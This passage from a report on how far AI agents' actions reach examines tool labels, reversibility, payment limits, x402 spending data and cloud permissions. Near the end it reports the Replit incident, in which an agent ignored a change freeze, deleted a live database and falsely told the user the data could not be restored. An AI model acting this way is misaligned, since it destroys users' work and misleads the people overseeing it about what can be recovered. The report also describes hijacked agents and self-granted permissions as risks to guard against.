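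In April, the project set up an interest group to consider the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four draft proposals and limits the group to making recommendations. One of the open questions in the charter is whether a tool's labels should be able to change from one call to the next. That could help with general-purpose tools, which a fixed label describes poorly.

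None of this has changed the protocol yet. The July 2026 revision removed sessions and reworked how servers request information from users, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no new labels or changes to the existing four. The protocol's list of accepted and final proposals, which has entries up to October 2026, includes none of the label proposals.

Trial software contributed by kapil8811 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* gives some idea of what the trust and sensitivity proposal might add. It would let developers declare whether a tool handles medical, personal or financial data or credentials, where its inputs and outputs go, and how severe its outcome could be. The severity field would be particularly useful for measuring consequence, but it would still be the developer's own assessment. MCP's current labels can't express whether an action is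 reversible, which Trofimov and Novikov identify as one of the main things an agent needs to know when a task fails halfway through.

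## When can an agent's action be undone?

A new MCP label for reversibility would be hard to fill in, because whether anyone can undo an action often depends on circumstances the tool's developer doesn't know. For example, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and tried to get the text back. In the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box, but in Safari it did not. Unsaved drafts in a rich-text editor were lost in all three browsers. Drafts survived in all three if the page had been saving every change on the user's computer.

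### Four grades of reversibility

| How far someone can undo the effect | Everyday tool | What undoing it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | Editing a private draft with a version history | Restoring the earlier text |
| By a second action that offsets it | Recording a sale in a shop | Taking the goods back and refunding the customer |
| Only before a deadline or at a cost | Booking a hotel room | Cancelling in time and paying any fee |
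| Never | Sending an email | Nothing, once someone has read it |

Offsetting an action is different from restoring the earlier state. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer returning goods. The sale may have led the shop to order more stock from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list. A refund reverses neither, and the shop has to decide what to do about each.

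An action can move from the third grade to the fourth without any change to the tool. For example, a hotel booking that is free to cancel on Monday may be non-refundable by Friday.

Researchers classify the reversibility of actions in different ways. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents whose instructions change while they work, counts an action as irreversible if offsetting it would be prohibitively expensive. Waghmare and Sufi put an action in a separate class, "hard to recover", if only a person or an outside process can reverse it, or if reversing it would take unlimited effort.

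### How a backup changes the grade

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a complete record of that state. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help. The third condition is that nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Waghmare and Sufi class a database tool that overwrites a record as irreversible, because the change takes effect immediately and the old value is lost. When they saved the old value before the call, a second command restored it, which moved the action from the worst grade to the best without any change to the tool. But restoring the record doesn't retract a message that the database sent automatically when the record changed.

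Restoring a backup can also do damage. In another test, an agent edited a file and a colleague later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but erased the colleague's work. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the colleague's. If both had changed the same line, the merge program stopped and left the file unchanged. An action therefore becomes harder to undo as other people build on its result.

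### A trip that goes over budget

Trofimov and Novikov use a travel booking to show how a plan can fail even when every tool works. An agent has 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is 100 euros over budget. The agent abandons the plan and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses 900 euros.

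The agent could have avoided the loss by asking for both prices first or placing a temporary hold on the flight. It could also have bought a refundable fare, quite possibly through the same booking tool. Whether "book flight" can be undone therefore depends on the inputs the agent chooses as well as on the tool.

Trofimov and Novikov separate five properties of an action, all of which could matter on this trip:

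| Property | Question | How it could matter on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | Is it harmless to repeat the call? | A second call could buy a second ticket |
| Invertibility | Can another action undo the effect? | The agent can cancel the hotel but not the flight |
| Timing | When does the effect reach the outside world, and can the agent delay it? | A purchase is immediate, while a hold postpones it |
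| Determinism | Does the same call always have the same effect? | A repeated request for "the best flight" could buy a different one |
| Commutativity | Do two actions give the same result in either order? | If two agents want the last room, whichever calls first gets it |

No single scale can rank actions on all five. Deleting a file is safer than adding ten euros to a balance if the connection drops and the agent repeats its call, because the deletion is idempotent and the addition isn't. But the addition is safer if two agents act at the same time. Two additions give the same total in either order, whereas deleting a file and then writing it leaves a file, and writing it and then deleting it leaves none.

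Commutativity describes a pair of actions, so it can't be a property of one tool. It can also depend on the situation. Two withdrawals commute if the account can cover both, but not if it can cover only one.

### A repeated payment, a leftover flight and a withdrawn offer

Trofimov and Novikov describe such failures with a model called an effect history. It separates what happened in the world from what the runtime, the software that carries out the agent's calls, records about it. The runtime may record an outcome as confirmed, failed or unknown, even though the effect either happened or didn't. An effect survives if it happened and nothing later neutralized it. The model yields eight kinds of failure, and three of them show most clearly why reversibility is hard to judge.

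A lost confirmation can lead to a repeated payment:

1. The agent pays an invoice, and the money leaves the account.
2. The confirmation never arrives, so the runtime records the outcome as unknown.
3. The runtime sends the payment again.
4. The supplier receives the money twice.

Even if step 2 returned an error message, the payment might have gone through, because a web error alone doesn't prove that nothing happened (*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, 2026). The runtime's other options are also risky. If it assumes the payment went through, the invoice may stay unpaid, and if it requests a refund, it may be asking for money that was never sent.

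One remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code for an action that the agent sends with every attempt so the provider can recognize repeats. MCP's idempotent label can mark an action as safe to repeat, but it doesn't supply a key.

The leftover flight is a different failure, because the runtime has an exact record of what happened. A cancelled plan can leave an effect behind if no action can undo it, if the runtime never takes that action, or if the action only partly works. Cancelling a booking is also a separate call that can fail and needs its own permission, so an agent whose credential covers bookings but not cancellations can't cancel the flights it books. Narrowing a credential usually limits the damage an agent can do, but in this case it makes the agent's actions harder to reverse.

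The third failure involves an outsider. Suppose an agent sends a supplier an offer, the supplier starts buying materials, and the agent then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal works, but the supplier has still bought the materials. The runtime didn't make that purchase and has no call that would reverse it. It can prevent this only by controlling when the supplier sees the offer, which isn't always possible, because an agent negotiating a price can't learn how the other side will react without making an offer.

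### What software can't repair from outside a tool

Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits on what a runtime can guarantee when it can only call a tool and read the reply. They derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to later work.

The repeated payment illustrates one of them. If the provider offers no reliable way to find out what happened, every way of finishing the job is risky. Waiting avoids a wrong choice but leaves the job unfinished. MCP's November 2025 revision added an experimental feature that gives the agent a reference number for checking on a long-running call. This helps, but the reply containing the number can also get lost.

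A runtime also has no general way to repair a conflict between irreversible actions whose order matters, so the calls must be put in the right order before they are sent. It cannot reverse an outsider's reaction either, as with the supplier's materials.

A runtime can't by itself guarantee that irreversible actions at several services will either all happen or none happen. If it buys a non-refundable flight and then crashes before paying a non-refundable conference fee, it may be unable to complete the plan or undo the flight. To avoid this, both services must prepare their part and wait for a common signal before completing it.

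Service providers could remove some of these limits. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services accept an identifier for the agent's whole task, pass it on to any other services they call, and, on request, reverse everything done under it. If providers adopted this, many actions would become easier to undo, though it wouldn't help with an email that someone has already read.

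### Compensating actions since 1987

The idea of offsetting one action with another is much older than AI agents. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applied it to a performance problem in databases. A transaction is a group of database operations that either all take effect or none do. Some transactions took hours or days, and other users had to wait for the records those transactions were using.

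Their solution was to split a long transaction into shorter ones, T₁ to Tₙ, and give each a compensating transaction C that undoes its work. They called the whole sequence a saga. The system guarantees one of two outcomes:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁, for some j from 0 to n − 1.

Either every step finishes, or the system offsets the completed steps in reverse order. The over-budget trip can't meet this guarantee because the non-refundable flight has no action that offsets it.

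Compensation reverses an action semantically but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier data. If a saga reserves an airline seat and later cancels it, the compensating transaction has to subtract one from the current number of reservations. Writing back the old number would leave out any bookings other customers had made in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi's file test shows what happens when a program writes back the old version.

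Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledge that some actions, such as firing a missile, may be impossible to undo. For a letter, they suggest sending a second letter that explains the problem, and for a cheque, asking the bank to stop payment. Their system does not try to notify other transactions that read a result before its compensation, which is an early form of the withdrawn-offer problem. They also recognize that a compensating transaction may contain a bug that leaves the system stuck. In that case, they suggest running alternative code or having a programmer fix it by hand.

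Modern advice to developers is similar. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making each compensating step safe to repeat, in case the compensation fails partway.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) reviewed public reports on 50 systems for running agents. None of the 38 harnesses and runtimes in practical use offered saga-style compensation, and only three of the 12 research systems had evaluated compensation for effects on outside services. The systems in practical use mostly try to prevent bad actions through human approval and sandboxing, or restore local files.

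### Holding actions back

Several research systems from 2026 avoid the need to undo some actions by delaying them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently according to how reversible they are. When an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the refundable reservations immediately but holds the confirmation email and tells the agent that the email is queued. Atomix sends the email if the plan succeeds; otherwise, it cancels the reservations and discards the email.

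One test included 500 emails that shouldn't have gone out because the surrounding plan had failed. Atomix sent none of them, while saga-style compensation sent 400. Two other methods that hold messages back also sent none once configured for the email tool. The advantage therefore comes from delaying irreversible actions.

Atomix relies on developers to mark irreversible actions in advance. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the emails, 300 of the 500 went out. On the over-budget trip, Atomix would protect the user only if a developer had marked non-refundable fares as irreversible and added a check on the total price. Atomix also can't guarantee that several irreversible actions will succeed together.

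*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent's file changes in a separate copy of the workspace and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It checks the whole task before applying the changes or sending anything. This can catch a plan whose steps look harmless individually, such as one that reads a log containing a password, summarizes it and posts the summary in a chat.

Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks in the researchers' test before they took effect, compared with 14 for versions of existing defences. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is fairly weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar risks. The evidence on local files is more direct. After each of 15 failed runs, Cordon restored the files well enough for the work to continue, whereas two common Git commands left a median of 73 differences.

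That precise restoration covers only local changes that pass through Cordon. Once a message leaves the outbox, Cordon can record what happened and support an attempt to compensate for it, but can't take the message back. Neither system can reverse what an outsider does in response.

These systems matter for measuring reach because the same tool and credential can carry different risks in different runtimes. An email tool is less dangerous if the runtime holds each message until the whole plan has passed its checks, although a sent message still can't be undone.

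### Giving reversibility a weight

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn reversibility into a number between 0 and 1. A person who knows the tools assigns each recovery method a confidence, w, and estimates any loss it involves. The score for one action is then:

- w if another action reverses it exactly, or if a limited form of reversal is available and its conditions currently hold
- w × (1 − loss) if another action only offsets it
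- 0 if it is irreversible, has an outside side effect, or fails the conditions for reversal.

A plan gets the score of its least reversible action. Suppose w is 1 for the hotel and the cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.1. The hotel scores 0.9, but the non-refundable flight scores 0, so the whole trip scores 0. POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on three kinds of customer-service task, and it raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations. It helped four of the six models on airline tasks but often made stronger models worse. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, so these results can't show whether the reversibility scores are right.

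Taking the lowest score makes sense for deciding whether to pause a plan, but it would be a poor way to compare integrations. Any integration with at least one irreversible tool would score 0, whether that tool buys a five-euro ticket or empties a company's account. A reversibility weight therefore needs a separate measure of the effect's size.

To assign a weight that reflects a real deployment, an assessor needs to know:

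- which inputs the agent can choose, such as refundable or non-refundable fares
- what earlier state someone saves before the action, and for how long
- who has the authority to restore it, and whether the agent's credential is enough
- what the deadline and cost of reversal are
- who outside could see the effect or react to it first
- whether reversal would destroy later work
- whether the service can recognize a repeated call and report what happened to an uncertain one
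- whether anyone has tested the recovery method.

Testing matters because documented methods can fail. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled saving a change in Git as restorable with a standard undo command. The command worked in ordinary cases, but if the user was in the middle of merging two versions, it lost Git's record of the merge.

Without these facts, even people who know the classification well can disagree. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 have a draft label of irreversible. Sufi later reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 new ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were more severe. The registry listed 31 tools as exactly restorable, but the review gave that rating to two of the tools it covered. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who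 might see a change and who could reverse it.

Neither set of labels is reliable enough to use as the correct answer. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any call it doesn't recognize as irreversible, which is sensible for deciding when to ask a person for approval. An index that followed the same rule would probably give most action tools the worst grade, because public listings seldom mention backups or refund terms. An index would be more informative if it gave each tool a range, from the best grade its design allows to the worst that could apply, and narrowed that range once the facts of a deployment were known.

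## How much money can agents move?

Payments are the easiest agent actions to compare by size because each has an amount. But public listings of payment tools omit the amounts, so the best-known figure is again a count of servers. Stein found 47 public MCP servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

### The payment-server count

The figure comes from the same collection of public servers that Stein used to separate read-only tools from action tools. A language model read each server's description and gave it a level of "payments autonomy":

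| Level | What the server offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No payment functions | Running commands and editing files on a computer |
| 1 | Information about payments | Showing a bank balance and past transactions |
| 2 | Payment requests | Creating a payment link for a customer |
| 3 | Payments through another company | Paying through Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Direct payments | Sending cryptocurrency with the wallet's private key |

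Despite their name, these levels mostly describe the route the money takes. A level 3 server might pay through PayPal without anyone's approval, while the owner of a level 4 wallet might have to approve every transfer. Stein acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it rather than on its tools.

It is also unclear which levels the count includes. Stein's text describes the 1,578 servers as having "payment execution capabilities", which suggests levels 3 and 4. The chart caption describes servers with "any tools for payments", which could include some that only display invoices. If the caption is right, fewer than 1,578 can move money.

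The count also leaves out some servers that can move money. Stein tells the model to give level 0 to Desktop Commander, a server that runs any command on the user's computer, because it is not focused on payments. An agent could still use it to send money if the computer held the right passwords or keys. An agent could also send money through a browser in which the user has logged in to a bank.

The count of 1,578 payment servers is a rough estimate. Six people checked the model's labels and agreed with 83% of them, but the kappa was 0.42, much lower than the 0.7 for the choice between perception, reasoning and action. The 83% is also less impressive because payment servers make up only about 8% of Stein's servers. In a random sample, someone who labelled every server "no payments" might match the model around nine times in ten.

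The growth in payment servers is more credible than the exact total. They increased about 34-fold, roughly in line with the public tools in Stein's collection, which increased 36-fold over the same period, from 4,888 to roughly 177,000. Stein's research summary reports a notable concentration in cryptocurrency tools, whose transactions may be irreversible.

The work is part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, whose staff helped make the monitoring useful to government. The monitoring gives officials early notice of new payment tools. For example, a server for a wallet from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official version. Stein suggests authorities could use such signals to decide which companies to interview and what usage data to request.

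The count of payment servers may include some that have never moved money. Anyone can publish a payment server, and it does nothing until somebody connects an account. The listing doesn't show whether that account is live or a test account, how much it holds, or whether anyone has capped the agent's spending.

### Five limits on a payment

The permission behind a payment tool can limit the amount, payee, time and number of uses, and can require human approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the limits in a signed permission called a mandate (AP2's *Payment Mandate*). The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, attaches them to a payment token (OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*).

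| Limit | AP2 | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A range for each payment and an optional total budget | A maximum |
| Payee | A list of allowed merchants | One merchant |
| Time | A range of payment dates and an expiry time | An expiry time |
| Number of uses | A frequency and an optional maximum | One |
| Human approval | The final purchase, or only the limits in advance | The purchase |

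The limits work best together. A cap of 100 euros on each payment does little if the agent can pay as often as it likes. The most an agent can spend under one permission is:

maximum loss = min(W, B, m × n)

W is the money available in the account, B is the total budget, m is the maximum per payment, and n is the number of payments allowed. A missing limit counts as infinite. Suppose an account holds 5,000 euros and the permission allows twelve payments of up to 100 euros each, within a total budget of 1,000 euros. The agent can spend at most 1,000 euros. Without the total budget, it could spend 1,200 euros, and without any limits, it could spend all 5,000.

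The formula leaves out whom the agent can pay and whether a person must approve the payment, but these can matter more than the amount. A thief who takes over an agent gains little if it can pay only the owner's electricity company. A person who must approve each payment can stop one of any size, provided they read the request before agreeing to it.

Somebody also has to enforce each limit. To apply a budget, AP2 requires a running total of what the agent has spent under the mandate. Checking each payment separately would miss a series of small payments that together exceed the budget.

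### Two wallets with the same tool

Suppose two companies each give an agent a wallet holding 20,000 euros. Both agents use the same server, whose "send payment" tool has the same description and inputs. One company caps spending at 50 euros a day, and the other sets no cap. The two agents would still have the same number of integrations, the same level under Stein's method, and the same labels from the server's developer.

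Suppose an attacker takes over both agents, which differ only in the permissions they were granted, and each owner notices on the third day. The capped wallet will have lost at most 150 euros, while the uncapped one may be empty.

A daily cap slows a loss but doesn't limit the total. If nobody noticed the theft, the attacker could empty the capped wallet in 400 days. How well the cap protects the money therefore depends on how often someone checks the account.

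How much money an agent can move also depends on where its spending cap is enforced. A hijacked agent can ignore a cap that exists only in its instructions. A cap in the server's code is stronger, but the agent can get around it if it can read the wallet's private key and sign transfers some other way. A bank or a program on a blockchain can refuse a payment over the cap whatever the agent does. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proposes the blockchain version, in which agents spend from pooled funds within limits that their owners set. This bounds the loss if someone steals an agent's key.

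### A card payment through AP2

AP2 can work with several payment methods, including ordinary cards. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user can either approve the final purchase or approve limits in advance and leave the agent to buy something within them. The second mode gives the agent more power. A purchase of this kind goes as follows, using the amounts from AP2's own example:

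1. The agent drafts the limits: up to $200, to one merchant, within one hour.
2. The user approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code and not on a language model. The signed mandate contains the agent's public key, so that another program can't use it.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout for $199.
4. The agent signs a second mandate that names the merchant, the amount and the card, and ties the payment to that checkout.
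5. The company that holds the card details checks the second mandate against the user's limits and releases a payment credential. The card network may check it too.
6. The merchant checks that the agent had permission to buy these goods, and its payment processor takes the money.
7. The merchant and the processor issue signed receipts.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so other parties have to check the limits with ordinary code. But it also requires agents not to present a mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. A hijacked agent could break that rule, so the rule offers protection only if whoever verifies the mandate also records its uses.

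The checks can enforce the user's limits, but they don't assess whether the agent chose well within them. If the limits allow any pair of running shoes under $200, the checks can stop the agent from spending $250 but not from buying the wrong size for $199.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched with American Express, Mastercard and Visa in November 2026, leaves less to the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase and a payment method that never gives the agent the card details. The agent pays with a token instead, and the user confirms with Face ID, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026). The first users are ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched an earlier shopping feature,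 Instant Checkout, in 2025 but soon moved away from it.

### A stablecoin payment through x402

Card payments are better suited to ordinary retail purchases than to the tiny purchases that software makes from other software. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites Stripe's standard US rate for online cards, which is 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a ten-cent purchase, the fee would be about three times the price.

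Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025 for such purchases. It uses stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, and in practice nearly always USDC, which is worth one US dollar. The name comes from a long-unused web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, a study from the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, sets out the steps:

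1. The agent requests something from a website, such as a data file.
2. The site replies with the 402 code and a price.
3. The agent signs an authorization for the payment and repeats the request.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorization, sends the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

The owner makes their main decision before the agent pays for anything, when they put money in the wallet. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, compares this to giving the agent an allowance. Nobody has to approve individual payments, and Hodge points out that the process has no place for a confirmation step or a review queue. Unless the owner adds a daily cap or a list of approved sellers in the wallet, the only limit on spending is the balance.

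### After a mistaken payment

For a card payment, the merchant can issue a refund. If it refuses, the customer can ask their bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant. The Agentic Commerce Protocol leaves refunds and chargebacks to the merchant and its payment provider, as for any other order, and ChatGPT Wallet keeps existing card protections for "eligible disputes".

With x402, a buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send the money back as a new payment. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that a facilitator passes the payment on and never returns funds.

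| What went wrong | Card payment | x402 payment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought the wrong thing within its limits | The merchant may refund it, but a chargeback is uncertain | The seller may send the money back |
| The seller delivered nothing | Refund or chargeback | The seller may send the money back |
| A thief took over the agent | The user can dispute the payments | The money is probably gone, up to the wallet's balance or cap |

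The first row could cause the most disputes. AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence, but AP2 leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others. The evidence could also help the merchant. If a user approved "running shoes under $200" and the agent bought the wrong size, the merchant has signed proof that the purchase was within the limits. The user's best option may then be the shop's ordinary returns policy.

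Non-delivery is a known weakness of x402. According to *A402* (2026), facilitators send payments without verifying that the seller did the work. *A402* proposes a payment channel that links the payment to the service, so that neither happens without the other.

On the earlier scale of reversibility, most card payments can be offset for a limited time, while an x402 payment can't be undone without the seller's help. The difference hardly matters for a purchase of a few cents, but it matters a great deal if a thief has the wallet's key and can take the whole balance in one transfer.

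### What agents have actually spent

x402 also provides the best public data on agents' spending, because every payment appears on a blockchain. Hodge names it as the only one of four emerging payment standards whose full volume is visible in this way. Grigera Naón reports a count by the analytics company Chainalysis, Ling and colleagues traced payments on Base, the blockchain that x402 uses most, and Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total.

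| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grigera Naón | Base, to the third quarter of 2026 | Over 138 million | Not given |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa | x402 after adjustments, from May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

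There are a huge number of payments, but most are small. The average in Ling and colleagues' data is about 32 cents, and Chainalysis found that more than 87% of payments were under ten cents. Stripe and Tempo's rival standard, the Machine Payments Protocol, handled only about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026, according to Visa.

Most of these payments also seem to have little to do with agents buying things. Ling and colleagues traced the money into and out of each wallet and found that 21.2% of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed group. Another 63.8% stayed within groups of linked wallets. In one such group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the group.

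Faking activity is cheap because the facilitator pays the network fees. Ling and colleagues calculate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in fees, all paid by the facilitator. Some of the linked groups may be legitimate, such as a company moving funds between its customers' agents. The researchers therefore put genuine independent trade between $187,861 and $20.3 million.

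Hodge tried to isolate payments made by agents. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million in trade. Under a loose test, any payer whose payments were small and varied in price counted as an agent, since it could plausibly be one. A strict test also required months of activity and either a public registration as an agent or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 0.6% of the remaining trade (about $154,000) under the strict test and 7.5% (about $1.9 million) under the loose one. Hodge estimates their spending at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

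This estimate may be too low. Both tests exclude agents that buy the same service at the same price every time, and Hodge accepts that many agents may work this way. The data also exclude card purchases, bank transfers and ordinary cryptocurrency transfers by agents. Still, although the data cover well over a hundred million payments, those that look like they come from agents total less in a month than many small shops take.

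Few losses have been documented, but some are large compared with what agents normally spend. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The sources include a 2025 report that hackers took $100,000 in Ethereum from AiXBT, an AI influencer. That is about nine times Hodge's highest monthly figure for all agents on x402. An agent's normal spending is therefore a poor guide to how much its owner could lose, which depends on the balance and the limits.

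### Many agents paying at once

Thousands of agents acting together could move large sums even if each agent is limited to small ones. Stein reports that financial regulators worry that agents will make riskier transactions, such as cryptocurrency transfers, at greater scale, with less oversight and fewer ways to reverse them. A related fear is an "agent bank run". Banks keep only part of their customers' deposits ready to pay out, so they can't repay everyone on the same day. Agents that run on the same language model might all respond to a rumour by withdrawing money within minutes. A faulty update to a popular model could have a similar effect even without a rumour.

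The pooled funds in *AgentBank* illustrate the problem on a small scale. Xiang and colleagues found that pooling reduced idle money by 52–77% compared with giving each agent its own wallet. They also analysed how much more the pool must keep in reserve when agents' demands coincide. Suppose 1,000 agents share a pool that keeps 10,000 euros ready, and each agent can spend up to 50 euros a day. If they all try to spend their full allowance on the same morning, the pool can pay only 200 of them, even though every agent has stayed within its limit.

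Some of the evidence supports the concern. Agents already spend quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, the median wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025, according to Chainalysis. Much of x402 also depends on a few shared parts. The largest facilitator handles 63.5% of payments on Base, and Hodge found that 99.6% of the value across three blockchains was in USDC. A failure of either would affect many wallets at once. Existing checks may not detect problems in time, because agents' payments are too small to trigger alerts about large sums and too frequent for alerts designed around human customers.

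The main evidence against the concern is that nothing like it has happened. Stein calls the structural risks from agents mostly theoretical. Spending of $11,000 a month can't threaten a bank, and buying data for a few cents is very different from withdrawing deposits. Ling and colleagues also found that the largest recipients on Base had almost no payers in common, so trouble at one would probably not spread far through its customers. For consumers, a scheme like ChatGPT Wallet would slow a run because a person has to pass a security check for each purchase.

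The x402 data don't cover ordinary bank accounts, so they don't rule out a run by agents with access to those accounts. Stein proposes that authorities track agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated agents are in particular markets or hours, and how closely their actions correlate. Some regulators already monitor how much critical firms depend on a few language models. Nobody has yet established what share of transfers agents would have to make before a shared mistake became dangerous.

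## What can agents change in computing infrastructure and physical equipment?

Agents can now send commands to much of the computing power that companies rent. In May, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced that agents can call any of its operations through a single tool. An agent could use that tool to read a log or to delete the database a business depends on. Unlike a payment, a command to delete a database has no sum of money attached. Tools that control physical equipment seem to be much rarer, but mistakes with them can injure people.

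### From reading logs to changing permissions

| Step | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Fetching an application's error messages | A log may contain a password |
| Changing code | Editing a file in a repository | Little, until someone runs the new code |
| Deploying | Putting a new version into live use | The service may fail for its users |
| Deleting data | Removing a database | The company loses its records unless a copy survives |
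| Changing permissions | Attaching a new policy to an account | The agent, or an outsider, may gain powers nobody intended |

A single server can cover most of these steps. AWS publishes one for Amazon EKS, its service for running applications in containers, and lists tools for reading logs, applying a new configuration, and creating, updating or deleting a resource. The server is read-only by default, but according to AWS Labs, one start-up option enables changes through five tools, including one that adds an access policy. An owner who only wants the agent to deploy an application therefore also switches on a tool for granting permissions, although the credential may still block it.

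The steps are less separate in practice than in the table. Many companies deploy automatically whenever someone changes the code, so permission to edit the code is also permission to deploy it. The new code runs with the application's own credentials, which can usually delete the application's data. Even reading can lead to deletion if the agent comes across a password or token, as happened in one of the cases below.

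### Why granting permissions is a separate class

AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts every operation into one of five levels:

| Level | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | Seeing that something exists | Listing storage buckets |
| Read | Seeing its contents | Downloading a file |
| Tagging | Changing only its tags | Tagging a role |
| Write | Creating, changing or deleting it | Deleting a storage bucket |
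| Permissions management | Changing who can do what | Changing a bucket's access policy |

The write level is too broad for measuring consequence, because it puts creating a database in the same class as deleting one. The separate level for permissions management is more useful because it covers the power to change what a credential can do, while the other four levels describe only what it can do now. How-To Geek gives the example of an employee whose account has full access to AWS's permission system, and who can therefore open their own user page and give themselves every other permission.

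An agent with the same access could do this too. The authority its credential carries today would then understate its reach, which would extend to everything it could grant itself. AWS offers a way to cap this, which AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes. An account can perform only the operations that both its policies and its boundary allow:

usable operations = P ∩ B

An agent can perform only the operations that its policies grant and its permissions boundary allows. If the boundary allows only reading and writing files in one storage bucket, an agent that rewrites its policies to grant itself everything can still do nothing else. This limit fails if the agent can also edit or remove the boundary.

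Changing a permission can also do damage that changing it back won't repair. If an agent makes a private bucket public for an hour, restoring the old policy doesn't retrieve the copies that strangers downloaded. An account or key the agent creates may keep working long after the task ends. AWS advises customers to restrict permissions management or monitor it regularly.

Amazon's permissions management class leaves out network controls such as security groups, which act as firewalls. An agent could expose a database to the internet by opening a security group, without any permissions in that class. An index that borrowed Amazon's levels would have to add network control operations and split deletion from the rest of the write level.

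The levels apply to operations, so they can't classify a tool that performs operations at every level. The AWS server uses the customer's credentials, and AWS says a call needs the same permissions as it would without the server. AWS used to have separate permissions for calling the server's read-only and read-write tools, but these no longer have any effect, so a company that used them to block the read-write tool needs a new rule.

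The replacement is a condition that identifies requests made through the server. A company can use it to let agents read stored files but not delete them, as AWS describes. However, an agent that also has a command line could send the delete request directly to AWS, and a rule that covers only requests made through the server wouldn't stop it.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

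Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran its commands anyway. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he later complained that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent broke another one within seconds.

The agent apparently didn't have to search for a password, because the platform connected it to the database. This was dangerous because, according to a Replit announcement quoted by PulseAugur, Replit applications had until then used one database for both development and live customer data. An agent that could change test records could therefore also change real ones.

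The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he couldn't restore it. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. An agent's claim about whether its action can be reversed is therefore poor evidence, even when the agent admits to a mistake.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced separate databases for development and live use. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published application uses the live one. This change greatly reduced what a mistaken command could destroy, without removing any of the agent's tools.

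### The course platform

The best-documented case is from February 2026. In his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev explains how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the platform behind his DataTalks.Club courses. The platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and rankings.
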